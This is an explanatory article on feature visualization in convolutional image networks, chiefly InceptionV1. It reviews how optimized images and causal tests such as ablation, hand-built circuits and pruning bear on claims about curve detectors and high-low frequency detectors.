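# Discoveries about network internals made through feature visualization, and how far causal tests confirmed them

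## What is feature visualization, and what would confirm a discovery made with it?

Feature visualization is a method for studying artificial neural networks, mostly those that classify images. A researcher picks one element of a trained network, and a program constructs an image that makes this element respond as strongly as possible. The image is a clue to what the element detects. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method as "activation maximization", a name still in use.

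Over the next dozen years, researchers using such images reported several kinds of element that few people had expected. Some respond to curves, others to boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas, and others to several unrelated things. In OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, some respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. A picture that looks like a curve suggests a curve detector, but it doesn't prove that the network contains one, much less uses it.

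### Units, channels and layers

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network computes new grids from it in stages called layers. Each new number is typically a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, with negative results replaced by zero. The multipliers in these sums are called weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the last layer gives the right labels for the training images. A unit, or neuron, is the element that computes one of these numbers. The number it produces for a given image is its activation, and a unit "fires" when its activation is high.

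Most of these discoveries come from convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the grid. A detector for vertical edges therefore works the same way in the top left corner as in the middle. The copies of one detector together form a channel, and researchers usually take the average over positions as the channel's activation. "Unit" can mean a single neuron or a whole channel, but in work on these networks it usually means a channel.

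Most of the early work concerns one network, InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and was trained on about 1.2 million images. Seven versions of it, with their predictions combined, won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest. The network has 22 layers with weights. It starts with a few ordinary convolutions, followed by nine larger blocks that each run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the results. Interpretability papers call these blocks mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b, often shortened to 3a, 3b and so on. Block 3a has 256 channels on a 28 by 28 grid, so one photograph produces about 200,000 activations there. Block 5b has 1,024 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. A label such as 4b:409 means channel 409 of mixed4b.

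InceptionV1 is long out of date as a classifier, but it remained the standard network to study because so much work had already gone into it. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk about his team's project at OpenAI, Olah said the network has roughly 10,000 neurons and estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of them quite well.

### Making the image

Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualization does the reverse. Write A(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x. The program starts from random noise and computes the gradient of A, a list with one entry for every pixel value, giving how fast the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. It then moves all the pixels a small step in that direction and repeats:

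new image = old image + ε × gradient of A at the old image

Here ε is the step size. The image needs some limit, because the activation of many units would otherwise grow without end as the picture got brighter. Erhan and colleagues treated the image as a vector of pixel values and rescaled it to a fixed length after every step.

In a large network, that limit isn't enough. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives an example from a classifier called CaffeNet. An image optimized for the "bell pepper" output strongly activates it, and the network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only static. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) suspect that part of the cause is layers that skip positions as they shrink the grid, because these leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They add that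 nobody fully understands the effect.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) for images of an unwanted kind, a step known as regularization:

maximize A(x) − R(x)

R might be the total difference between neighboring pixels. This discourages static, but also sharp edges, which may be what the unit detects. A second remedy is to shift, rescale or rotate the picture at random before each step. Static that excites the unit only at one exact alignment loses its effect when the picture moves by a pixel, but a curve keeps its shape. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps per image. At each step they padded the picture by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. They also adjusted the picture's spatial frequencies and decorrelated colors instead of its raw pixels. This improved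 the images a good deal, though they could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also led it to different results.

A much stronger constraint is to search only among the outputs of a second network that has learned to generate realistic photographs. The resulting images look far better, but nobody can be sure which parts came from the unit under study and which from the generator. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied the method to a model that predicts human brain activity, and avoided generators because one that has learned faces may produce a face whether or not the target brain region prefers them.

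One image can also mislead by being only one of several that would do. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimize several images x₁, x₂, … together and reward them for differing. For each image xₖ they compute a table Gₖ that records which channels of a layer fire together: its entry for channels p and q is the product of their activations, summed over all positions. Two images with similar tables have similar textures. The full objective is then

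maximize Σₖ [A(xₖ) − R(xₖ)] + λD, where D = − Σ cos(Gₖ, Gⱼ) over all pairs k ≠ j

The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and falls as they diverge, and λ sets how much the difference counts. For example, the single optimized image for unit 4a:143 has two eyes and downward curves, much like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess. Photographs broadly supported that guess, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resemble dog fur. However, the pressure to differ can also add unrelated things to the images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give stray eyes as one example.

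The method has changed little. *SALVE* (2025) still uses noise, a penalty on large pixel values, a smoothness penalty and random transformations, but its images maximize features from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

### Dataset examples, and a dumbbell with an arm

The alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, which are called dataset examples. These are real pictures, and a researcher can also select images that activate the unit weakly or moderately, whereas optimization gives only the extreme. But different things often appear together in photographs. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit fires for a bird on a branch, it may be responding to either the bird or the branch. Olah's example is unit 4b:409, which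 fires for photographs of dogs. It could be a dog-head detector, but it could equally be a detector for snouts or for the kind of fur found on heads. The optimized image contained a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, and Olah took this as evidence that the unit detects heads.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that an optimized image establishes a causal link, because everything in it is there to make the neuron fire more. This is nearly right, but the penalty, the random transformations and any diversity term also shape the image, so some of its content may be due more to them than to the neuron.

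In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) reported an early discovery made with feature visualization. Starting from noise, they generated images for a classifier's output categories, requiring only that the images share simple statistics with natural ones, such as correlation between neighboring pixels. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training images had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

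A rule about neighboring pixels can't draw an arm, so the arm must have come from the classifier, and arm-like shapes must raise its dumbbell score. If the images had been made with a generator trained on photographs, the arm might have come from the generator instead. The pictures don't show whether the network would miss a dumbbell lying alone on the floor, or whether the guess about the training photographs is right. Both would have been easy to check, but the post offers only the pictures.

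Optimized images can also be unnatural. Bladon and Bent produced an image for the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. The image has recognizable facial features, but their model predicted an activation of 0.339 for it, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a face. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a trade-off in which searching a dataset may turn up only weak examples, while optimization may produce strong ones unlike anything the network normally meets. They propose sampling from the distribution closest to natural images that still reaches a required average activation. This multiplies the probability of each natural image by exp(β × activation), where β sets how strongly to favor the feature. They draw the samples with an image-generating diffusion model, which softens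 the trade-off but brings back a learned model of what images look like.

### What makes a unit fire, and what its firing does

A phrase like "dog-head detector" can express two different causal claims. An input-side claim is about what in the image makes the unit fire, such as the claim that 4b:409 fires for dog heads. An output-side claim is about what the unit's firing changes in later layers or in the network's answer, such as the claim that the network uses 4b:409 to recognize dogs. The output-side claim needs different evidence from the input-side claim.

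Feature visualization is a causal experiment on the input side only, since it varies the pixels and measures the chosen unit's activation. The gradient runs only through the layers between the image and that unit, so deleting everything after the unit would leave the picture unchanged. (The dumbbell is a special case because its unit was an output of the network.) The experiment also covers only the extreme of the unit's range. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, which tests what people learn from the images, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) note that a complete description of a function generally takes more than its extrema.

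To test an output-side claim, a researcher has to interfere with the unit itself. Ablation sets the unit's activation to zero or to its average, and the researcher measures what changes. Forced activation, usually called clamping in work on language models, holds the unit at a chosen high value whatever the image and lets the rest of the network run. Weight editing changes or removes the connections into or out of a unit, ideally after the researcher has written down what should happen. For example, Olah reported in his talk that a network misclassified animals that faced right after a detector for right-facing heads and necks was removed.

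Interventions also have limits. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper mostly about language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that an ablation can show how a particular edit changed a particular measure on the inputs tested, but not that the ablated part is the only mechanism for the behavior or that the effect would carry over to other inputs.

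In language models, what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it moved the model's output toward war. Together, the two observations suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. Across several models, descriptions written from activating inputs were usually better at predicting what triggers a feature and worse at predicting what it does to the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports worse results for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even for the 0.6 percent of neurons that GPT-4 scored as best explained, the descriptions predicted activations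 poorly, and interventions found no evidence that the neurons had a causal role in the concepts named. These figures come from text models and don't transfer to InceptionV1, but there too, showing what activates a feature doesn't establish what the feature does.

### A toy case

A unit with two inputs and weights 3 and 4 has activation 3x₁ + 4x₂. Suppose its inputs must have length 1 (x₁² + x₂² = 1). The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. At a starting input of (1, 0), the activation is 3. One step with ε = 0.1 moves the input to (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling it to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), where the activation is 4.04. The next step raises the activation to 4.56. Further steps converge to (0.6, 0.8), where the activation reaches its maximum, 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This best input is the pair of weights scaled down to length 1, and Erhan and colleagues note that the same holds for any unit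 in a network's first layer.

Suppose the next layer multiplies this unit's activation by 2 and outputs the result. On the input (0.6, 0.8) the output is 10, and ablating the unit lowers it by 10. If the next layer instead multiplies the activation by 0, ablating the unit changes nothing on any input. The optimized image is (0.6, 0.8) in both networks.

Even with the multiplier at 2, the effect of ablation depends on the input. On (0.8, −0.6) the activation is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so ablation changes nothing. If all the inputs in use gave activations near 0.5, ablation would lower the output by about 1, and the drop of 10 would require an input that never occurs.

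Ablation can also miss a unit that affects the output. Suppose a second unit has the same weights as the first, and the output is twice the larger of the two activations. On the input (0.6, 0.8), both activations are 5 and the output is 10. Ablating either unit leaves the output at 10 because the other is still at 5, but raising either one to 8 raises the output to 16. When a network has redundant units, a null result from ablation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a unit has no effect on the output.

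In the last variation, the image shows only part of what the unit responds to. Let a unit compute the larger of x₁ and 0.9x₂. Its best input of length 1 is (1, 0), with activation 1. Anyone who saw only that input would conclude that the unit ignores x₂, but (0, 1) gives an activation of 0.9. Starting the search from several random points would reveal this here, but it often fails in real networks, where Nguyen and colleagues report that different starts tend to converge on similar images. They also mention a CaffeNet unit that responds to both human faces and lion faces. The diversity term and a look through the dataset examples are both meant to show the different inputs that activate such a unit.

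### Which evidence bears on which claim

Researchers have gathered several other kinds of evidence about units they first named from images. Some of the methods come from older work in visual neuroscience, where experimenters showed animals controlled patterns and recorded single cells. The others are possible only because every weight in an artificial network can be inspected.

| Evidence | What the researcher does | Claim it can support |
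| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimized image | Builds an image that maximizes the activation | Input-side, at extreme activations |
| Dataset examples | Collects existing images at various activations | Input-side, for natural images, with correlated things left mixed together |
| Synthetic stimuli | Draws or renders images with known properties | Input-side |
| Tuning curve | Varies one property, such as orientation, and plots the activation | Input-side, including moderate activations |
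| Reading weights | Inspects the connections into and out of the unit | Input-side from the incoming weights; from the outgoing ones, a prediction about the output side |
| Rebuilding by hand | Writes new weights from the supposed algorithm and compares the units | Input-side; output-side too if the network still works with the replacements in place |
| Ablation and forced activation | Sets the unit's activation and measures later layers or the answer | Output-side |
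| Weight editing | Changes connections and checks a prediction | Output-side for outgoing weights, input-side for incoming ones |
| Recurrence | Searches for the same kind of unit in other networks | Neither directly |

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for curve detectors, the best-studied case, and thought the same toolkit would work for other units. Most of the arguments concern what makes the units fire. For the one about how the network uses them, the researchers examined the outgoing weights and found that they lead to units for circles, spirals and similar shapes. This makes an effect on later units likely, but it does not measure an effect on the network's final answer. They also allowed that some rare second kind of stimulus might make the curve detectors fire.

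Recurrence across networks is harder to classify as evidence. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, and called this evidence anecdotal. If the same kind of unit keeps appearing in networks with different designs, it is probably not an accident of one training run. It may also do something useful, since training is unlikely to keep producing a unit that no later layer relies on. But this is an inference about why the unit exists, and confirming what it does in a particular network still requires switching it off and observing the effect.

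## Do curve detectors really detect curves, and how do they work?

The most thorough check on a discovery made with feature visualization concerns ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and other members of Olah's team at OpenAI published a long study of only these units. They chose curves because researchers disagreed about whether single neurons detect anything a person could describe. Nearly everyone accepted that a network's first layer contains edge detectors, but many doubted reports of detectors for eyes or cars. Curves fall between the two. They are also easy to draw, and layer 3b is close enough to the pixels to trace every connection back to the image. Training rewarded the network only for naming the object in each photograph, not for finding curves.

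The ten units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds to its own orientation. Olah and colleagues don't count a unit as a curve detector if it responds to larger shapes containing curves, such as circles or spirals, or mainly to straight lines or sharp corners.

People who argue over whether a neuron "detects curves" often mean different things by it, so Cammarata's team separated four claims:

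- Causality: curves themselves make the units fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: the units respond to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and largely regardless of color, brightness and texture.
- Purity: the units have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together, the units cover every orientation.

All four are input-side claims.

### Curves, or something that comes with curves?

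Every optimized image for these units shows a curve, even when the team added a diversity term, which should have revealed anything unrelated that activated a unit about as strongly. This is also some evidence of purity, meaning that the units respond to curves alone. The images share contrasting colors on the two sides of the curve and short lines that cross its edge at right angles.

The team wrote that these images, together with a second technique described below, "establish a causal link". Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 3b:379 show clocks, so judging from the photographs alone, the unit could be detecting clocks or dials with numerals. Optimization produces a curve without starting from a clock, which is good evidence against the clock explanation.

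Drawings are an even cleaner test because the experimenter can choose the shape and hold everything else fixed. The team wrote a program that draws curves of any orientation and curvature. The best drawings drove the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one in 576 activations on photographs can lie that far from the average, whatever their distribution. Curves alone, without an object such as a clock, are therefore enough to make the units fire very strongly.

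The optimized images and the drawings show that curves cause the unit to activate, but they don't show what effect the unit has on the rest of the network.

### How one unit responds to photographs

The team studied how unit 3b:379 responded to photographs from ImageNet, the network's training set, to see its ordinary behavior rather than its extremes. They limited this part of the study to one unit because some of the work had to be done by hand.

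A unit's weighted sum, before negative values are set to zero, shows how close the unit came to firing when it stayed silent. For 3b:379, this sum averages about −200 and is positive in only 11 percent of cases. Positive values become exponentially rarer as they get larger.

The team then randomly sampled image patches from each part of this range. The patches with the highest values contain curves much like the one in the optimized image. Weakly positive patches contain curves that are too flat or turned a little too far. Patches with values near zero mostly contain straight lines or no arcs, though some contain curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values come from curves turned more than 45 degrees away, so these curves lower the unit's value more than the absence of any curve does.

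A patch produces only one number, so the team used a second technique to find which part of the patch was responsible. 3b:379 sums the activations in layer 3a, each multiplied by a weight, so each product is the contribution of one 3a unit at one position. The team took the absolute values of these contributions and optimized an image to activate the same 3a units in the same proportions. The resulting image roughly shows what pushed 3b:379 up or down. The curves stood out in these images, and the team concluded that the curves, rather than the clocks around them, made the unit fire.

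Cammarata also labelled more than 800 patches by hand without seeing the activations. The patches came in equal numbers from activation bins 100 wide. He sorted them into curves close to the unit's orientation, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and opposing curves more than 45 degrees off. The labels matched the activations well, with different labels falling in clearly different activation ranges.

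However, many patches that activated the unit were not among those Cammarata had labelled as curves or imperfect curves. The team's sketches for many of these patches showed faint curves. Cammarata had found subtle curves hard to judge because hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages, and the team suggested that in such cases the unit was better at spotting curves than a person. This may be right, but the sketches are weak evidence for it. They consist of the shapes that excite units in 3a, and several of those units detect lines and simpler curves. A sketch made from these shapes will tend to contain curved strokes even if the units fired by mistake. A better test would have been to have a second person, without afterimages, label the same patches.

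### Why there is no recall figure

Researchers usually describe a detector by its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, and its recall, the share of all real cases on which it fires. The team didn't plot either as a curve, because the recall would have depended mostly on labelling mistakes.

A small rate of labelling errors can make an excellent detector appear to miss most curves, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that out of a million patches, 890,000 leave the unit silent and 1,000 excite it strongly, and that all 1,000 are curves. If the person labelling wrongly marks 1 percent of the silent patches as curves, that adds 8,900 false curves. Strong firing then appears to catch only 1,000 of 9,900 curves, or about 10 percent.

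In the real data, most of the patches labelled as curves come from the range where 3b:379 fires weakly or not at all, because that range contains almost all patches. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. Some of these patches may also be real curves that the unit failed to detect, and the labels can't distinguish those from labelling errors.

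The team measured how much each kind of patch contributes to the unit's average activation. The average is the sum of a × p(a) over all activations a, where p(a) is the probability of activation a. Each term can be divided according to the labels of the patches that produce that activation. An activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand patches counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten, since both products are 0.5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the activation of 3b:379.

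The team considered this consistent with a true curve detector and attributed the 45 percent of activation without a curve label to wrong labels and occasional misfires on noisy images. That share is large for a unit described as pure. Any second function would have to appear mostly in weak firing, because strong firing reliably indicates a curve. Whether weak firing matters depends on how later layers use it. The measure assumes that a unit influences later layers in proportion to its activation. The team called this a reasonable estimate but noted that some later operations pass on only the highest value in a neighborhood, which would make strong firing more important.

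### Drawn curves, drawn angles and fragile responses

Photographs don't come with labels for orientation or radius, so the team used drawn curves to test how generally the units respond. They plotted each unit's activation against orientation and curvature, and the active region is roughly a triangle. The unit responds to only a narrow range of orientations when curves are gentle, and the range widens as they tighten. This is because a tight arc turns through more directions than a shallow one of the same length, and a full circle contains every curve orientation.

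Changing the color of the drawings or filling in the shapes made little difference to the units' responses. The units also respond to curves with a wide range of radii. They even respond partly to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations.

The units might respond to anything with roughly the right slope, not just to curves. To check, the team tested angles, meaning two straight lines that meet at a corner. An angle excites a unit somewhat when one of its lines matches the slope of the unit's curve at that point, and most when both do, which is when the angle most resembles the curve. The team then drew a series of shapes that change step by step from an angle into a smooth arc, and each rounder shape excited the unit more than the one before it. The units therefore respond partially to angles and edges, to the extent that these resemble a curve.

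The same plots show that tiny changes in orientation or curvature can change a detector's activation a great deal, which appears as thin wisps across the active triangle. Activations for two drawings that a person can barely tell apart may differ by several standard deviations. The team described the detectors as "fragile and non-robust" and found the same problem in edge filters as early as the network's second layer. They had varied only orientation and curvature, and expected that someone free to change every pixel could find worse cases. A detector therefore responds to curves of its preferred orientation in general, but may respond weakly to a particular one.

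### Covering the circle

To test the family claim, the team took photographs that activate one unit and rotated them while recording all ten. Each unit's activation follows a bell shape around its best orientation, and as one unit's activation falls, its neighbor's rises. The ten units therefore detect rotated versions of the same feature.

The ten curve detectors cover the full range of orientations only roughly. The team also drew a radial tuning curve, in which direction from the center represents a curve's orientation and distance represents the activation. For the ten units, this plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other units in 3b, which the team called double curve detectors because they respond to curves at two orientations, help to fill these gaps. Researchers who later applied sparse autoencoders to the same network found further curve features in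 the gaps, so the layer as a whole may well cover every orientation.

In the third convolutional layer, conv2d2, and in 3a, a curve detector that responds to one orientation also responds weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The team called these secondary responses echoes and found none in 3b. One layer later, in 4a, the units no longer respond to plain curves in the same way. Unit 4a:406 responds to upward curves and has two extra responses that are puzzling until one sees the photographs that activate it, which show the tops of cups and pans at an angle. The team preferred to call it a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, but admitted that this was a judgment call.

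In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, offer an explanation for both the gaps and the echoes. They trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose basic elements are small groups of directions instead of single directions. In InceptionV1, one group of 16 directions stayed active for curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve rotated through 360 degrees, the group's activity traced a closed loop.

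Any such loop can be written as a sum of waves. The first repeats every 360 degrees, the second every 180 and the third every 120. Here the first three waves accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variation. Suppose a unit reads off a mixture of the first two, so that its response to a curve turned by θ from its best orientation is

a cos θ + b cos 2θ

with negative values replaced by zero. At θ = 0 the response is a + b. At θ = 180 degrees it is b − a. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the unit responds with 1.3 to its best curve and with 0.3 to the opposite one, which is a weak echo. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the value at 180 degrees is −0.6, which becomes zero, and there is no echo.

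On this account, the layer represents orientation as one continuous quantity. The ten units sample it at ten places, and the gaps are orientations that no unit samples. Fel and colleagues describe the individual neurons as a fractured view of a single structure. Because enough waves can fit almost anything, they compared their result with a random baseline and found it far from random. The original findings about what excites each unit still hold, but the number of units is no longer meaningful. The explanation of the echoes is inferred from the shape of the loop. Removing the second wave from the activations and checking whether the echoes disappear would test it more directly.

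*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends radial tuning curves beyond convolutional networks to features in vision transformers, a newer kind of network that cuts an image into patches and processes them together. Each test image has a curve in every patch, and the angle and curvature vary across images. For each angle, the plot shows a feature's highest activation across all patches and all images with that angle. This can make a feature look somewhat more general than it is, because a feature that fires for only one curvature at a given angle looks the same as one that fires for all of them.

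### The combing lines

Optimized images of curve detectors show short lines across the edge of the curve, which the team called combing, although the optimization objective did not specify them. Combing appears in many networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of objects. It may also have a biological parallel. When another group ran a similar procedure on a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, one of the most effective images was a circular shape with lines sticking outward.

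The team listed several possible explanations for combing and didn't favor any of them. Many curved objects in the modern world have lines at right angles to the curve, such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim. Combing might also help the units contribute to detecting fur. Or a line at right angles may contrast more with the curve than a plain background does.

Under the last explanation, combing is a side effect of how the network computes. A curve detector has to distinguish a single curve from a texture of parallel stripes, so parallel lines next to the curve should reduce the detector's activation. In the second layer, lines at right angles to an edge already suppress the detector for that edge. Giving such lines a positive weight may be a simple way to get the needed suppression, with a built-in limit on its strength. If so, the combing visible in the optimized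 image really does excite the unit but has no purpose of its own.

These ideas lead to different predictions. For example, if spokes and clock marks cause combing, a network trained on images without them should not show it. The team did not determine which idea is correct.

### From edges to curves

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) examined how the network computes the units' response to curves. The computation spans five layers. The first consists mostly of color-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes of one orientation and width. Later units combine these into rough line detectors, then combine those into proper line detectors and small, early curve detectors. The units in 3b combine the line and early curve detectors into full curve detectors.

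In the last step, a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each position, connects each early curve detector in 3a to each curve detector in 3b. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, with small or negative weights around them. So the 3b unit is excited when small pieces of curve with the right slope appear at each point along its arc. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the slopes match better.

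A toy curve detector reproduces several results from the experiments with drawings. It checks three positions along its arc, adds 1 for each position where an early detector finds the right slope, subtracts 1 for each position with the opposing curve, and then subtracts 0.5 from the total. A full arc gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. An angle gives 1.5 if both its lines match the ends of the arc and 0.5 if only one does. An opposing curve gives −3.5, which becomes zero. As in the experiments, a curve excites the unit most, an angle less, and an opposing curve not at all.

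The weights for different orientations are also nearly copies of one another. Number the curve detectors and the early curve detectors in order around the circle, write W(i, j) for the grid from early detector j to curve detector i, and let R turn a grid by the angle between neighboring detectors. Then, roughly,

W(i + 1, j + 1) = R[W(i, j)]

Olah's team calls this pattern equivariance. Understanding one detector is enough to understand the others, and because the earlier layers repeat in the same way, equivariance reduces the amount to be understood about fiftyfold. It also helps to rule out wishful thinking, because one curve-shaped grid could be a coincidence, but a whole family of grids that turn in step with their detectors is very unlikely to be.

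The account is still a simplification. Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Together, these could have an important effect that inspecting only the large weights would not reveal. The grids they show also merge two steps of the computation and leave out the point between them where the network replaces negative values with zero.

### A curve detector written by hand

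The team wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of a new network according to their understanding of InceptionV1's curve-detection algorithm, without copying InceptionV1's weights. The network has about 50,000 parameters and builds up to curve detectors through what Olah described as hundreds of neurons over five layers. The team did not train the network, so training could not have corrected mistakes in their account of the algorithm.

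*Curve Circuits* compares the hand-built detectors with the natural ones on drawn curves. The two respond in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations. This strongly supports the account of the wiring, because a pattern in the weights that was merely pleasing would be unlikely to produce a working detector.

The hand-built network lacks the original's robustness to color and texture, so comparing them on plain drawings favors the hand-built network. The comparison shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves in drawings, but InceptionV1 has to find them in photographs of fur, foliage and bad lighting. Some of the small weights that nobody understood may help it do this, though this is a guess. Part of the research for *Curve Circuits* traced how the shape detectors take in more texture and color information with each layer, so the team knew the simple account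 was incomplete.

A more demanding test would be to replace InceptionV1's natural curve detectors with the hand-built units and check whether the network still classifies photographs correctly. If accuracy fell when the curve detectors were removed and recovered with the replacements, that would also support a claim about how the detectors affect the network's output. The team reportedly did substitute the hand-built neurons and compare performance, but a search found no accuracy figures for either removing or replacing the curve detectors. The edit Olah presented in his talk involved a head detector, not the curve detectors.

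Cammarata's team used the curve units to trace outlines in photographs and fit smooth mathematical curves to those outlines. This makes the units useful to people and adds evidence that the units respond to curves, but it doesn't measure how much the network's answers depend on them.

### Which connections does a unit need?

The circuit diagrams leave out most of the connections. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justifies the choice of which connections to show, and how much of a unit's behavior survives if only those remain. They chose the connections with an algorithm instead of by eye.

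Pick a unit f in a trained network and a set of images. The aim is to keep at most κ connections, delete the others, and change the unit's activations as little as possible:

minimize Σ |f(full network, x) − f(pruned network, x)| over all images x

The remaining connections keep their original weights, without retraining, because the pruned network is supposed to be already present in the original. Trying every combination of connections would take too long, so the algorithm separately scores each kernel, the small grid of weights connecting one channel to another. If a kernel contributes a at some position, deleting it changes the unit's activation f by about −a times the gradient of f with respect to a. The kernel's score is the average absolute value of this product over positions, and the algorithm keeps the kernels with the highest scores.

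Hamblin and colleagues tried this and two similar scores on 60 channels in each of several networks, including AlexNet, an influential early classifier, and a version of Inception. They judged each score by how well the pruned activations correlated with the originals on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. All three scores worked better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights. Reading circuits from weight diagrams can be misleading, because a connection can have large weights and still do little for the unit being studied.

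Pruning affected some units much more than others. In a version of AlexNet trained to have few strong connections, all 896 channels tested kept a correlation above 0.99 with their original activations after half of their connections were removed. A few kept most of their behavior with only one connection in a thousand. In one extreme case, channel 56 of AlexNet's third convolutional layer, 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to the channel were enough to give activations highly correlated with the originals. Those 13 kernels mainly detect a magenta dot to the right of center. The channel's optimized image suggests something far more complicated, and would have misled a researcher who didn't have the pruned circuit.

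The test closest to curve detectors was done on a channel in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer that responds to concentric circles. According to the circuits account, a circle detector combines curves of several orientations. Hamblin and colleagues drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and rotations, found one that excited the channel strongly, and pruned the network to the connections needed for that arc. The remaining circuit still responded to arcs of the same rotation at other sizes, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. A second circuit, pruned for an arc at a different rotation, behaved the same way. The two circuits shared fewer than a tenth of their connections.

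They then drew right-angled corners. These pushed the channel's activation below zero at every size and rotation, even though a corner touches the matching arc at both ends and might be expected to produce a weak positive response. The connections responsible again differed with the corner's orientation. The channel seems to have a separate mechanism that prevents it from responding to squares as it does to circles.

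This result agrees well with what Olah's team had read from InceptionV1's weights, and it comes from intervening on a different network rather than inspecting weights. It doesn't test the ten units in 3b. It is also still evidence only about what activates a unit, because the pruning preserves the chosen unit's activation whether or not the network's output changes.

In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) extended the method to AlexNet's 1,000 output categories. For each category, they kept only the connections that contribute most to its output, and they scored the resulting circuit by a measure they call circuit substitution accuracy. The median category needed 5 percent of the connections to reach 85 percent of the unpruned score.

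With somewhat more connections, the score often rose above that of the full network. The median peaked at 188 percent of the unpruned value, with 13.3 percent of the connections left. Andrade and colleagues suspect that inhibition in the full network settles conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of the interference. If so, a pruned circuit that scores well leaves out part of what the full network does. The scores also apply to whole pathways. They show that a few connections can carry most of what a category needs, but not how much of it depends on any one kind of unit, such as a curve detector.

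## Are high-low frequency detectors real, and do brains have them too?

Curve detectors surprised few people, because biologists had already found cells in animals that respond to curves. One layer earlier, in 3a, Olah's team came across fifteen neurons that each fire for a patch of image with fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurry area on the other. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) named the neurons after this contrast in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* and wrote that they would not have expected to find them.

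"Frequency" here means spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. Ten dark stripes across a picture have a frequency of ten cycles per picture width, and two broad ones have a frequency of two. Real textures mix many frequencies. Fur, gravel and printed text contain a lot of high frequencies, while a clear sky or an out-of-focus wall contains mostly low ones.

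Nobody expected high-low frequency detectors, which helps with two worries about studying networks neuron by neuron. Researchers may recognize only the features they can already imagine, and they may see what they expect to see, such as curves in ambiguous pictures. Expectation can't explain how the team first noticed these detectors, though it could still have affected how the team read later evidence after naming the neurons.

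### What makes them fire

The optimized images for these neurons all show a busy pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other. When the team added a diversity term for neuron 3a:136, the images varied but kept this contrast. Other patterns appeared along the boundary, which the team thought probably lay outside the area that affects the neuron.

The photographs that most strongly activate 3a:136 fit the same description. Many show something sharp and textured in front of a blurred background, such as a microphone's lattice, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others show the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark.

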